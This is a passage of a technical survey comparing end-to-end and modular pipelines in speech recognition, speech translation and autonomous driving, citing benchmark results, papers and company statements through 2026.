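The training data contained dictation and conversation but no audiobooks. External language models helped most on the audiobooks, as expected, because their text supplied a style that the training data lacked. Internal estimation gave the best results in every row, but the evidence from meetings is limited because that test contains only about 5,000 words, so an improvement of half a point is about 25 words.

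Meng and colleagues also measured how well the internal models predict text on their own. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices a model faces for the next piece of text, out of about 4,000 possible pieces here. A separate language model trained on the same transcripts had a perplexity of 30, compared with 99 for the transducer's internal model and 797 for the attention recogniser's. The speller in an attention network is therefore a poor language model when it gets no sound, even though its place in the design suggests that role. This fits Glasmachers' point that joint training does not ensure that modules keep their intended roles.

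Engineers can train a recogniser's internal language model directly. In *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Kanda and colleagues (2021) added an auxiliary loss that trains the relevant parts of the recogniser to predict transcripts without the audio. This intermediate supervision needs no new labels. They describe the result as "more modular" and report no loss of accuracy. Combined with subtraction of the internal language model's scores, the method reduced word errors by up to 31.5% on audiobooks and up to 11.4% on Microsoft's own test sets, relative to ordinary training with shallow fusion.

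Subtraction has practical drawbacks. Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, object that it complicates the search and depends on an estimate that may be wrong. They instead trained one language model to represent the difference between the external and internal models, and it beat subtraction in most of their tests. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points to the computation needed to run a language model at every step of the search. The density ratio method needs two language models in addition to the recogniser.

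### Pretrained encoders and decoders

Engineers can also use unpaired speech and text to pretrain parts of the system before joint training. An encoder, which turns sound into features, can learn from recordings without transcripts. For example, wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook's researchers introduced in 2020, hides stretches of a recording and learns to pick out the hidden content from a set of alternatives. HuBERT, a successor, groups similar slices of sound and learns to predict the group of each hidden slice. Such training is called self-supervised because the labels come from the recording itself. Engineers then add an output layer and train the network on transcribed speech.

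At the other end, a large language model (LLM) can serve as the decoder. It receives the encoder's features, often through a small adapter, and generates the transcript. Srivastav and colleagues distinguish it from an ordinary transformer decoder by its earlier training on large collections of text, which lets it work as a language model on its own. The table shows some of their results on short English recordings. Speed is the number of hours of speech a system transcribes in one hour.

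| System | Encoder | Decoder | Word errors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Conformer | transformer | 5.42% | 525 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Conformer | LLM | 5.52% | 280 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Conformer | LLM | 5.63% | 418 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Conformer | transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | Whisper, trained further | LLM | 6.62% | 54 |
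| CrisperWhisper | Whisper, trained further | Whisper, trained further | 6.67% | 84 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Whisper | transformer | 7.44% | 146 |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2 | wav2vec 2.0 | transformer | 8.14% | 66 |

(A Conformer is an encoder that combines attention with convolution. Whisper is OpenAI's recogniser, trained on large amounts of speech in many languages.)

Six of the ten most accurate systems use an LLM as the decoder, but the top one does not. Voxtral and CrisperWhisper both build on Whisper, and their error rates are almost the same even though only Voxtral has an LLM. These systems also differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the decoder. The ranking also changes on longer recordings, where Canary Qwen has a higher error rate (11.2%) than a later version of Parakeet (10.7%) that it beats on short ones. An LLM also brings a strong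 internal language model, so it may write plausible words that nobody said, as page parsers sometimes do.

The best system with a self-supervised encoder, from Meta, ranks only 53rd in English. But it covers more than 1,600 languages, most of which have little transcribed speech, and its average error rate across five other European languages is 4.39%, against 4.81% for Whisper Large v3. Self-supervised training probably helps most in languages where transcripts are hardest to get, and an English ranking doesn't measure that benefit.

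### Whether the result is still end-to-end

Prabhavalkar and colleagues listed eight meanings of "end-to-end" in speech recognition. The table applies them to a recogniser with shallow fusion and to a self-supervised encoder joined to an LLM:

| Meaning | Shallow fusion | Pretrained encoder and LLM |
|---|---|---|
| One joint model | no | yes |
| One search that uses every source | yes | yes |
| Joint training on one objective | no | in the last phase at most |
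| One kind of training data | no | no |
| Training from scratch | yes | no |
| No pronunciation dictionary or similar source | yes | yes |
| No vocabulary built outside the model | usually no | no |
| No knowledge of the task in the design | partly | partly |

Google's 2017 system was also not end-to-end in the second sense, because the network narrowed the choice to a few transcripts before the large language model ranked them.

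The pretrained system has two of the three properties that people most often conflate. It runs as a single network, and it needs no phoneme labels or other intermediate labels between the sound and the text. But like layer-wise pretraining, it lacks a single training objective, because its encoder learned to fill in hidden sound and its decoder learned to continue text.

The last phase of training decides whether the system meets Glasmachers' definition of end-to-end learning. If engineers adjust every parameter on transcribed speech, they train the whole system jointly on the final objective, although from a much better starting point than random initialization. To save computation or protect what the LLM has learned, they may instead keep the LLM fixed and train only the encoder and the adapter. The gradient still passes through the LLM, as it does through a fixed solver, but training does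 not update the LLM to reduce recognition errors. If the LLM consistently gives too high a probability to a wrong word, the encoder can only compensate by changing the features it sends, which may then describe the sound less accurately.

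## Translation of text and speech

In text translation, single networks replaced pipelines within a few years of their first strong results in 2014. Researchers have been building single networks for speech translation since 2016, but pipelines still compete with them.

### Phrase-based translation

The pipeline that single networks replaced was the phrase-based system, as described by Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003) in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*. It has four parts:

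1. Word alignment links each word in a large collection of translated sentences to the words that translate it.
2. The phrase table lists pairs of matching word sequences taken from the aligned sentences, with probabilities estimated from how often they occur.
3. The language model, trained on text in the target language alone, scores how natural a translation sounds.
4. The search divides a new sentence into phrases, translates each one and arranges the results. A reordering model usually penalises moving phrases far from their original positions.

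The phrase table includes a pair of phrases only if no word in either phrase is linked to a word outside the pair. For the sentences "ich habe den Brief gelesen" and "I have read the letter", the table includes "den Brief" = "the letter" when all five word links are correct. If the aligner misses the link between "den" and "the", the table also includes "Brief" = "the letter", which could later turn "mein Brief" into "my the letter". If the aligner instead adds a wrong link between "den" and "read", the table loses both "den Brief" = "the letter" and "gelesen" = "read".

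The usual measure, alignment error rate, gives these two mistakes similar scores, 0.11 and 0.09, although one adds phrase pairs and the other removes them. Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, observed that dozens of papers had proposed better aligners, but none had shown that a significant drop in this error rate led to significantly better translations. They found that a measure with an adjustable balance between missing and wrong links predicted translation quality better. Nearly the whole field was using a pipeline with this objective mismatch.

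### Tuning on the final score

Och had already addressed part of the problem in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003). A phrase-based system gives each candidate translation e of a sentence f a weighted sum of scores from its parts:

$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_m \lambda_m h_m(e, f)$$

Och chose the weights λ that gave the best translations on a development set, according to BLEU or a similar metric. Gradient descent can't do this, because BLEU changes only when a different candidate ranks first. But if only one weight varies, each candidate's total score is a linear function of that weight. Suppose the language model scores candidate A at −4 and candidate B at −2, and their other scores add up to −2 and −5. With a weight of λ on the language model, the totals are −2 − 4λ and −5 − 2λ, so A ranks first below λ = 1.5 and B ranks first above it. Och's method finds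 all the crossing points for the development set, calculates the metric in each interval between them, and chooses the best interval. It then moves on to another weight.

Tuning is much more limited than joint training. It typically sets about a dozen weights and does not change the alignments, the phrase probabilities or the language model, which are trained separately. It can make the system rely less on the phrase table as a whole, but it cannot remove the entry that pairs "Brief" with "the letter".

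### The change to neural translation

A neural translator has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation word by word. Training adjusts every parameter to raise the probability of the correct next word. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reported a BLEU score of 34.8 for English-to-French translation by combining five such networks, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system. In the same year, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio) added attention, which let the network learn which source words to use for each output word without a separate aligner.

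By 2016, neural systems were winning public evaluations. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch reported that human judges ranked their systems first or joint first in seven of eight translation directions, among systems using only the supplied data. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that the neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based product when people compared their translations of isolated simple sentences.

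Google's researchers also trained their network further on a score close to BLEU. BLEU rose, but human judges saw no improvement.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that the advantage of neural over phrase-based translation depended on the amount of training data. They trained English–Spanish systems on 0.4 to 386 million words of translated text. With the smallest amount, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based system 16.4, or 21.8 with a larger language model trained on extra Spanish text. With 24 million words, the neural system scored 25.7 and the ordinary phrase-based system 24.7. With all the data, the neural system scored 31.1 and the phrase-based system with the larger language model 30.4.

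They also compared attention with word alignments. The two often agreed, but in one German–English system the attention was consistently off by one word. This is another sign that jointly trained modules do not necessarily do what they were designed to do.

Sennrich and Zhang (2019) found that much of neural translation's weakness on small datasets came from poor settings. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, they trained German–English systems on only 100,000 words. A standard neural system scored 0 and a phrase-based one 15.9. After they adopted newer training techniques, shrank the vocabulary and randomly switched off more of the network during training, the neural system scored 16.6. But neither system had extra text to learn from. Koehn and Knowles's larger language model had added more than five points on their smallest dataset, so a language model trained separately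 on extra text might still have put the phrase-based system ahead.

### What a transcript loses and gains

A cascade is a pipeline that transcribes speech and then translates the transcript. *Consistent Transcription and Translation of Speech* (2020) traces the design to 1988. A direct system translates the speech without first committing to a transcript.

A transcript normally leaves out emphasis and intonation. If an English speaker stresses the name in "Anna paid", the French translation may need to be "c'est Anna qui a payé". *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) adds that translation models trained on written language can be poorly suited to transcribed speech.

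Dividing the text before translating it can also cause errors. *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022) compared the two designs on subtitles, using the same training data. Its cascade divided the transcript into caption blocks and translated each one separately, so a badly placed break could leave a block without words needed to translate it. The direct system scored 3.9 BLEU higher on average and kept almost 90% of its subtitles within the length limit, compared with 78% for the cascade.

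A cascade can use much more training data than an end-to-end model, and it gives engineers a transcript to check when a translation is wrong. *SpeechT* (2025) notes that engineers can also easily add a translator for legal or medical text. A product that shows captions in both languages needs them to agree, and they are more likely to agree when the translation is made from the transcript.

Some languages have no standard spelling, so transcripts are hard to produce. In *Listen and Translate*, Bérard and Pietquin (2016) gave this as a reason to build what they called the first end-to-end speech translator, which used no source-language text. They suggested that bilingual speakers could create training data by reading a text in one language and saying it aloud in the other.

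### From the first direct systems to a draw

*Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech* (2017) reported that a direct system trained without Spanish transcripts beat a cascade by about 1.8 BLEU when translating Spanish telephone conversations into English. Training the direct system to predict transcripts as a second task added at least 1.4 points. Both designs scored about ten points below a translation model given perfect transcripts.

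Other comparisons contradicted this result. According to *Phone Features Improve Speech Translation* (2020), cascades were still the best systems in the 2018 and 2019 evaluations at IWSLT, the main annual conference on speech translation. The amount of training data explains part of the disagreement. In *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019), a direct model beat a cascade built from matching parts when both had the full training set, but not when they had only part of it.

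The kind of data matters too. *GigaST* (2022) used 10,000 hours of speech paired with machine translations. Direct models beat the cascade when both were trained only on this data, but a cascade whose translation model was trained on more text scored about two BLEU points higher than the direct models. These results fit the mixed record that Sperber and Paulik described in 2020.

In *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) compared strong systems of both designs on English talks translated into German, Italian and Spanish, and had professional translators correct the outputs. The overall gap between the designs had closed, and the remaining differences were too subtle for people to tell the designs apart or prefer one.

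### IWSLT in 2025 and 2026

Large language models then improved the translation stage, and cascades again outperformed direct systems. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that cascades did consistently better in the 2024 and 2025 IWSLT campaigns, across several language pairs and recording conditions, especially when they combined a strong recogniser with a strong language model.

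The 2025 entries show how the two designs have changed. In *KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of several recognisers, a language model to merge their transcripts, a translator, and a final step to refine the translation. The same team built an end-to-end model for a different task, in which one system had to follow many kinds of spoken-language instruction. In *CUNI-NL@IWSLT 2025*, Luu and Bojar (2025) joined a fixed speech encoder to a language model for English–German translation. They trained this end-to-end system to transcribe, to translate, and to do both at once, so it also learned from transcripts. In *NAIST Offline Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2025*, Widiaputri, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline and an end-to-end system around the same language model, Qwen2.5.

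In simultaneous translation, the system has to start before the speaker finishes, so the delay added by a second stage matters more. Macháček and Polák (2025), in *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models in CUNI Submission*, used both end-to-end and cascaded systems across four language pairs. Their systems beat the organisers' baseline by 2 BLEU from Czech into English and by 13 to 22 BLEU from English. Cascades remained in use for this task in 2026, and *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) cites two cascaded entries from that year's campaign, including one called NeMo.

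### Speech language models against cascades

In the broadest recent comparison, Papi and colleagues tested 12 cascades, four direct speech models and six speech language models, which connect a speech encoder to a large language model. All but one of the systems compared were open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. The tests covered translation between English and German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, and from English into Dutch. An automatic metric, xCOMET, estimated quality on a 100-point scale without a reference translation. When two systems differ by two points, people agree with the metric's ranking about 90% of the time.

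Cascades were the most reliable overall. Only two speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, regularly matched the best of them. The direct models usually did worse, and their main weakness seems to be in language. OWSM scored 51.7 on FLEURS, a set of read sentences, when it translated speech from English by itself. The score was 91.8 when OWSM only transcribed the speech and the language model Aya translated the transcript.

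Such comparisons mix the effect of the design with the quality of the language model. The researchers therefore also compared Qwen3-Omni with cascades that used Qwen3, the language model it was built on:

| Test | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper + Qwen3 | Best cascade with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
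| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| European Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| European Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| WMT videos, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Qwen3-Omni beat the Whisper cascade on every test. It also beat the best cascade for each test on five of the seven, but all seven differences were under two points. These results are the best evidence in the study for joint training, but they don't isolate its effect, because Qwen3-Omni also had additional training on speech.

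The differences between conditions mattered more than these averages. Background chatter reduced every system's score by at least 38%, but most speech language models handled it at least as well as cascades. In noisy recordings, recognisers often output words that nobody had said, and the translation model, which had no access to the audio, repeated or amplified the mistake. Cascades with the recognisers Canary and OWSM scored almost as well on whole talks as on short segments, as did the speech language model Voxtral. Two other speech language models, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio, scored over 90% lower on whole talks.

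Cascades also did better than most of the other systems on emotional speech, which seems to contradict the argument about lost intonation. But xCOMET scores written translations, so its scores probably depend little on whether a system conveys the speaker's tone. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether spoken translations convey what the speaker intends. The best system was 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale, so systems still lose this information.

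Because the parts of a cascade are interchangeable, Papi and colleagues could trace one fault to its source. They measured how much more accurately each system translated the gender of men than of women in sentences about people's occupations. Negative numbers mean that it did better on women:

| Recogniser | With Aya | With Gemma3 | With Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 17.8% | 26.1% | −3.9% |
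| Seamless | 19.0% | 26.5% | −3.1% |
| Canary | 17.7% | 25.7% | −4.0% |
| OWSM | 18.9% | 25.2% | −4.2% |

Changing the language model moved the gap by about 30 points, compared with less than two for the recogniser. An engineer who wanted to reduce this bias would therefore know to replace the language model.

Native speakers also rated translations from one strong system of each kind, on 60 items for each of eight language pairs. The cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral 80.4 and the direct model Seamless 78.3. Seamless scored lower mainly because of Chinese, where it got 54.9. Without Chinese, the three averages are within about a point, much as Bentivogli and colleagues found in 2021. The cascade did best on all three pairs into English, while Seamless led by at least five points from English into Spanish.

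The size and design of the models can affect speed more than whether the system is a cascade, although cascades are often said to be slower because they run two models. Qwen3-Omni and the cascade with Aya each took about 27 to 34 times as long as the direct models, while Voxtral was up to 33 times faster than these two.

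## Autonomous driving

A bad steering decision changes where the car is and therefore everything its cameras see afterwards, whereas a bad translation doesn't change what the speaker says next. Small driving errors can build up in ways that tests on recorded examples won't reveal, yet much of the evidence about driving designs comes from such tests.

### From camera to steering wheel

In the modular design described in NVIDIA's safety report, perception software turns sensor data into a model of the car's surroundings, and prediction software estimates where other road users will go. A planner then finds and scores possible paths, and a controller turns the best one into steering, braking and acceleration. NVIDIA's software runs more than 20 neural networks at once, alongside many conventional algorithms.

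The end-to-end design goes back to ALVINN (1989), a neural network that turned images of the road into steering commands. In 2016 NVIDIA trained a larger network, PilotNet, on recordings of human drivers, and it steered a car on real roads using a front camera.

One weakness of copying a driver's steering is that the network can average incompatible choices. If half of the recorded drivers at a T-junction steer 30 degrees left and half steer 30 degrees right, a network that minimises squared error will predict the average, zero, and drive straight on. Guan and colleagues describe how later researchers solved this by giving the network a route command, such as "turn left", as a second input.

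The other weakness of learning from human driving is that small errors build up. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a heading error of one degree moves sideways by about 26 centimetres every second, so after four seconds it is about a metre out of place. Careful drivers are rarely in that position, so the training data include few examples of how to recover from it, and the model's next error is likely to be larger. ChauffeurNet (2019) addressed this by adding artificially disturbed paths to the training data.

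### Keeping the stages inside one network

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu et al., 2023) argues that a network trained to predict a path directly, without supervision of perception or prediction, offers too little assurance of safety and is too hard to interpret on busy city streets. Its system, UniAD, keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction as parts of one network. The parts pass each other queries, learned lists of numbers that might represent one car or one stretch of lane. A query can hold more detail than a labelled box, and gradients can pass through it.

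The design was meant to avoid both the errors that accumulate across separate stages and negative transfer, in which tasks that share a network make each other worse. The paper reports that extensive ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time, supported the design.

Later results on the value of the intermediate tasks are more mixed. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that learning perception and planning together instead of separately raised its driving score by 2.8 points out of 100. But training that improves planning can make perception worse. *DualAD* (2024) found that perception became slightly worse under end-to-end training, as it had in UniAD. The two-stage example showed the same conflict between a final loss and an intermediate loss.

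*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a driving system trained without hand-drawn 3D labels. In tests on recorded drives, UAD's planned path led to a collision within three seconds in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and UAD ran 3.4 times as fast.

According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), UniAD's designers tested its planned paths only against recordings. A collision in this test means that the planned path overlaps with an object in the recording. No car has followed the path, and no other driver has had a chance to react to it.

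### What recorded drives can't show

In an open-loop test, the system proposes a path at each moment of a recording, and researchers compare that path with the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system drives the car, usually in a simulator.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined nuScenes, the recorded dataset that most end-to-end researchers used for open-loop tests. It found that a planner could match the best published scores using only data on the car's own motion, with no view of the road. It attributed this partly to an imbalance in the dataset.

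For example, suppose that in 99 of 100 clips the driver continues at a steady 10 metres per second. A blind planner, which only extends the car's current motion for three seconds, has an average error of 0.3 metres in these clips. In the last clip the driver stops for a pedestrian after 15 metres, but the blind planner predicts 30. Its average error over all 100 clips is about 0.45 metres. A planner that sees the pedestrian and stops correctly, but is half a metre off in every clip, scores worse.

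Imitation can also teach a network the wrong cause of a driver's actions. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network trained on the recordings may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a fundamental problem for systems that learn by imitation.

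The car's own past can mislead a network in the same way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that repeat the previous action. If a driver waits at a red light for a minute and the system records ten frames a second, repeating the previous action is right in all but one of 600 frames, but a car that always did this would stay stopped after the light turned green.

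Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, note that such imitators have a low open-loop error but perform poorly in a closed loop. They vary the starting conditions to find out which inputs influence the expert, then hide the rest. They tested this remedy on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm. The 2019 study also tested its remedy only in simplified settings.

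The modular design gives engineers a simpler defence, because they choose what each stage receives and can withhold the car's previous actions from the planner. They can also remove this input from an end-to-end network, but a network that receives several video frames can still infer the car's motion from them.

### A rule-based planner wins a competition

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) evaluated the same planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan has a reactive closed-loop test, in which other vehicles respond to the planner's car, and a non-reactive one, in which they repeat their recorded movements.

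The researchers started from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than 20 years old for following the vehicle ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl[1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^{2}\bigr]$$

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* a safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. With a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and s* = 10 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 0.74 m/s² if the gap is 40 m and brakes at 3.2 m/s² if the gap is 5 m.

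Their improved planner, PDM-Closed, uses this formula to generate 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It assumes that other road users will keep their present speed and direction, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and scores it for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. It picks the best, but makes an emergency stop if even that path is expected to end in a collision within two seconds. The scores in the table are out of 100:

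| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, with learned correction | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Recorded human path | human | 80 | 94 | 100 |

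The planners' ranking in open-loop tests was almost the reverse of their ranking in closed-loop tests. PDM-Open got the best open-loop score, although it is a small network that receives only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other traffic. PlanCNN drove best among the purely learned planners, and Dauner and colleagues suggest that this may be because its input excludes the car's own motion.

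An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries. Its learned part adjusts only the points on the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each path before the planner makes a new one, so the learned part has no effect on how the car drives. The learned part doubled the open-loop score by predicting more accurately what a human driver would have done.

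The result is strong evidence against judging planners by open-loop scores. It is weaker evidence for the modular design as a whole, because nuPlan gives every planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. A real car has to work these out from its sensors, and joint training is supposed to help most with errors passed from perception to planning. PDM-Closed also chooses its paths with a scoring function that closely resembles the one used in the test. This probably contributes to its lead over the recorded human path in the reactive test, along with the recorded path's inability to respond when other vehicles behave differently.

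### Closed-loop evidence since 2025

Guan and colleagues list five driving systems from 2025 and 2026 and report tests on full closed-loop routes for only two, SimLingo and LEAD. Both were tested in CARLA, a simulator with artificial streets. SimLingo combines driving with language and is trained to make the two agree.

LEAD improves the training demonstrations by reducing the differences between the information available to the simulated expert and the information available to the network. Simulated experts usually have access to the position of every object, so an expert may brake for a child hidden behind a van. The camera images show only the van, so a network trained on them can learn either to brake for vans or to ignore the example. The same problem can arise in any system trained on final outputs, because a correct action is a poor label if the reason for it is missing from the input.

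UAD's 2024 closed-loop results also came from CARLA. On a set of long routes, UAD scored 41 points higher than VAD, a network trained with more intermediate labels. This is evidence against the view that good driving requires such labels, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

UniTeD's gain of 2.8 points was measured on NAVSIM, a benchmark that falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM scores a planned path for safety, progress and comfort, but other traffic doesn't react to the car. Guan and colleagues cite a comparison of NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The comparison suggests that safety-based scores predict closed-loop performance better than distance from the human path does, though some systems rank differently on the two benchmarks.

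Driving systems with high average scores can still fail in unfamiliar situations. Fail2Drive, a 2026 benchmark, tests systems on matched pairs of familiar and altered scenes, and Guan and colleagues report that strong systems can do much worse on the altered ones.

### What the companies are building

Tesla and the London company Wayve are the best-known supporters of end-to-end driving. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Tesla moved to an end-to-end model a few years ago and uses only cameras. Wayve designs its system for many combinations of sensors and chips, and says it has tested the system in hundreds of cities without first mapping their roads.

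Wayve's engineers argue that pre-programmed safety logic fails in unusual situations because nobody can write rules for all of them. But their own system produces a safety map of the traffic and identifies safe paths through it, rather than going straight from pixels to steering. This hasn't fully reassured Nissan, which plans to use the system in a van by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief called the system the most advanced, but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

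Mobileye's researchers took the opposite side in 2016, when they argued that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training separate, meaningful components.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, rejects both many small modules and a single network from pixels to steering. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it writes that developers once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green. It calls the result "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale, and prefers fewer, larger models. It rejects the single network because people can't easily tell how such a network makes its decisions. Its cars therefore have an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that violates them.

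Waymo describes this checker as AI-based, so it needs its own evidence that it is reliable. As with redundant sensors, engineers can multiply the checker's failure rate by that of the driving models only if the two fail nearly independently. If both rely on the same perception system and it misses a pedestrian, the checker will approve the path no matter how strict its limits are.

False alarms matter too. If the checker wrongly rejects one path in 100,000 and the car considers ten paths a second, the checker will intervene unnecessarily about once every 2.8 hours.

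NVIDIA sells both designs in one product. Its product page describes a safety-certified perception and planning stack paired with an end-to-end stack that runs a model called Alpamayo. In September 2026, NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun said that each stack proposes a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates the paths in real time and selects one, according to Nikkei Business Special's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026), a sponsored account of an industry event.

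According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had described a slightly different rule in January, in which a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low. The difference could matter when Alpamayo is confident but wrong, because a rule based only on confidence would leave it in control, whereas an arbiter that compares the paths themselves might reject its choice. Either kind of arbiter needs evidence just as Waymo's checker does.

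NVIDIA told S&P Global that its software also contains tens of thousands of monitors for errors and corrupted results, which it compared to error correction in computer memory. Such monitors can detect a damaged calculation, but they may miss a bad plan that the network has calculated correctly. Alpamayo also writes out reasons for its decisions, which NVIDIA says help engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. That depends on whether the written reasons match what produced the action, and Guan and colleagues list mismatches between the two as a main risk of such models.

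At the same event, a PwC consultant said that mainstream development combines rules for safety limits with end-to-end learning for judging situations. Turing, a Japanese company, presented a system closer to ALVINN, in which a single model handles every step from the images of seven cameras to control of the vehicle. The company also wants to use language as an intermediate representation so the car can explain its decisions.

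### Records on the road

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record described here, with more than 200 million miles by August 2026. By July it was offering paid rides in about a dozen cities. Waymo itself concludes from its safety data that its cars are already making roads safer where they operate.

Even 200 million miles of driving provide little evidence about the rarest outcomes. If a fleet drove that far without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so this record could not show that the fleet was safer in this respect. The same distance would provide more evidence about minor crashes, which are much more common.

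Supervised driving needs separate treatment because a person can correct the system's mistakes. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses NVIDIA's paired stacks, was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP's safety ratings. Those ratings cover crash protection and features such as automatic emergency braking, but not how often the car would crash without supervision. Wayve's tests in hundreds of cities show that its system can operate in many places, but the number of cities doesn't indicate how often it would crash. Wayve and Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, were still planning their robotaxis in mid-2026.

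A lower crash rate for Waymo than for a camera-only competitor would not show which software design is safer, because Waymo also uses radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and detailed maps of the areas where it operates. Waymo's miles come from cars with all three kinds of sensor, so they can show that the combination works but cannot prove, as Waymo argues they do, that cameras alone are not enough. Waymo has also changed its software over the years, so its total mileage may mix results from several designs.

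Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop, but told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer. To compare the designs fairly, engineers would have to test both with the same cars, sensors, maps, routes and supervision. They would also have to drive enough miles to detect a difference in the rate of serious crashes.

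## Whether trained networks rebuild the stages inside

Nissan's worry about how Wayve's system makes decisions would matter less if jointly trained networks learned the stages of a modular pipeline on their own. A speech recogniser trained only on transcripts might still identify speech sounds first and then words. Engineers could then find those stages inside the network and check them one at a time.

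The hope that a trained network rebuilds the old stages contains three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the information is present, so that someone examining a speech recognition network's internal activity can tell which sound the speaker is making. The second is that the information appears in the old order, with sounds in earlier layers than words. The third is that the network uses the information as the old stage did, so that its choice of words depends on the sounds it has identified. Engineers need the third claim to be true to trace a fault, but most of the evidence concerns the first two.

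### Reading sounds from a speech recogniser

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given property from a network's internal activity, while the network itself stays fixed. Take a layer that outputs two numbers for each slice of sound:

| Sound and voice | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| "s", low voice | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "s", high voice | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| "m", low voice | 0.1 | 0.3 |
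| "m", high voice | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A probe that predicts "s" whenever the first number is above 0.5 is always correct. Another probe can predict the pitch of the voice from the second number just as reliably.

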